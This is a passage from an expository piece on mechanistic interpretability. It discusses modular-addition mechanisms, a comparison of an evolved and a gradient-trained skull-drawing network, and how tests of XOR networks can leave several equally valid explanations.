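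The clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. If the network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula could explain at most about 81 per cent (the limit for large p is 8/π²), so the scores are also evidence against treating the network as a pure pizza. The first layer might still begin with something like a midpoint if later steps remove most of the dependence on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention respond directly to the sum of the angles, which might contribute to this.

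Work from 2026 supports what both mechanisms share, which is placing numbers on circles and combining them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a robust finding across studies of modular addition, though many networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments had no circles, which is a reason for caution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that generates images of the answer also adds using trigonometric identities. Neither result settles whether all these networks combine the two numbers in the same way. The number of mechanisms also depends partly on how specifically they are described. The clock and the pizza both place numbers on circles and combine them, but only the clock does so by multiplying their cosines and sines.

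### Two networks that draw the same skull

The organisation of individual units can differ much more clearly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so one can see what the neuron contributes.

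The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Over many generations, visitors bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then started the same architecture from random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to match the skull's colours. The two pictures look identical.

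In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, and the neurons show irregular patches that look little like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several parts of the network handle a single concept, and entangled because properties that should be independent affect each other.

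They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth without affecting the rest of the skull, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The two unmodified networks therefore produce the same pixels, but they respond differently to the same kind of change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this problem as representations that match in observation but differ under intervention.

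Kumar and colleagues also tried the directions in which activity varied most, and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But Saha and colleagues found order in the tanh networks when they trained a map to search for separate subspaces instead of looking at units. Kumar and colleagues did not try this, so the trained network may be just as orderly as the evolved one along directions they did not test.

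Kumar and colleagues picked the sweeps they show, which could also have exaggerated the contrast. They say they chose the best-looking sweeps for both networks while keeping them representative, and they published all the others. The mix of activation functions does not explain the disorder, because training with only ReLU units gave similarly disordered results.

A more serious limitation is that evolution may have favoured the property that the weight changes test. Picbreeder's visitors chose among networks with random changes, so a network whose changes produced recognisable new pictures had a better chance of leaving descendants. Gradient descent trained its network only to match the finished skull. This does not weaken the evidence that identical pictures can come from differently organised units. But the study analyses only three pictures in detail, so it is weak evidence about how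 large models organise what they learn.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They infer that it used different algorithms for different objects, but different outputs guarantee only that the model's internal states differed. A single addition mechanism that received a slightly wrong number from the animal question would make the same mistake.

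### Several explanations of one network

The skull and the modular sums show that two networks can behave alike and work differently. A separate problem is that a single network can have several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a network computes XOR with two ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(A + B)

unit 2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The output is on if unit 1 minus twice unit 2 exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs that are on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 |
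|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that unit 1 computes OR, unit 2 computes AND, and the output is on when OR is true and AND is false. Another is that unit 1 computes XOR, with a value of 1 meaning true and 0 or 2 meaning false, and the output copies this result. Both explanations fit every row of the table.

An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. With both inputs off, we can set unit 1 to 2, its value when both inputs are on. Under the first explanation, the output should turn on, because OR is now true and AND is still false. Under the second, it should stay off. The sum is 2, so the output turns on, and the second explanation is wrong.

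Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether researchers' tests, including interventions like this one, always leave a single explanation. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network. Many different circuits did so without error, and the neurons in each one could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in several ways. A network can have more than one perfect circuit if, for example, it contains two copies of the same calculation and either can turn on the output. Each copy is then a complete circuit by this test.

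They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. For each step of the algorithm, they gave the matching neurons the values they take on another input, as in the intervention above, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both passed every test, each with more than one set of neurons. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

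Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does so reliably. It is a problem for someone asking which units a behaviour depends on, because equally successful explanations involve different units. Stricter criteria, or combining several kinds of test, might reduce the number of candidates. Nobody can check every candidate in a large language model, so a perfect score for one explanation does not show that the others would fail.
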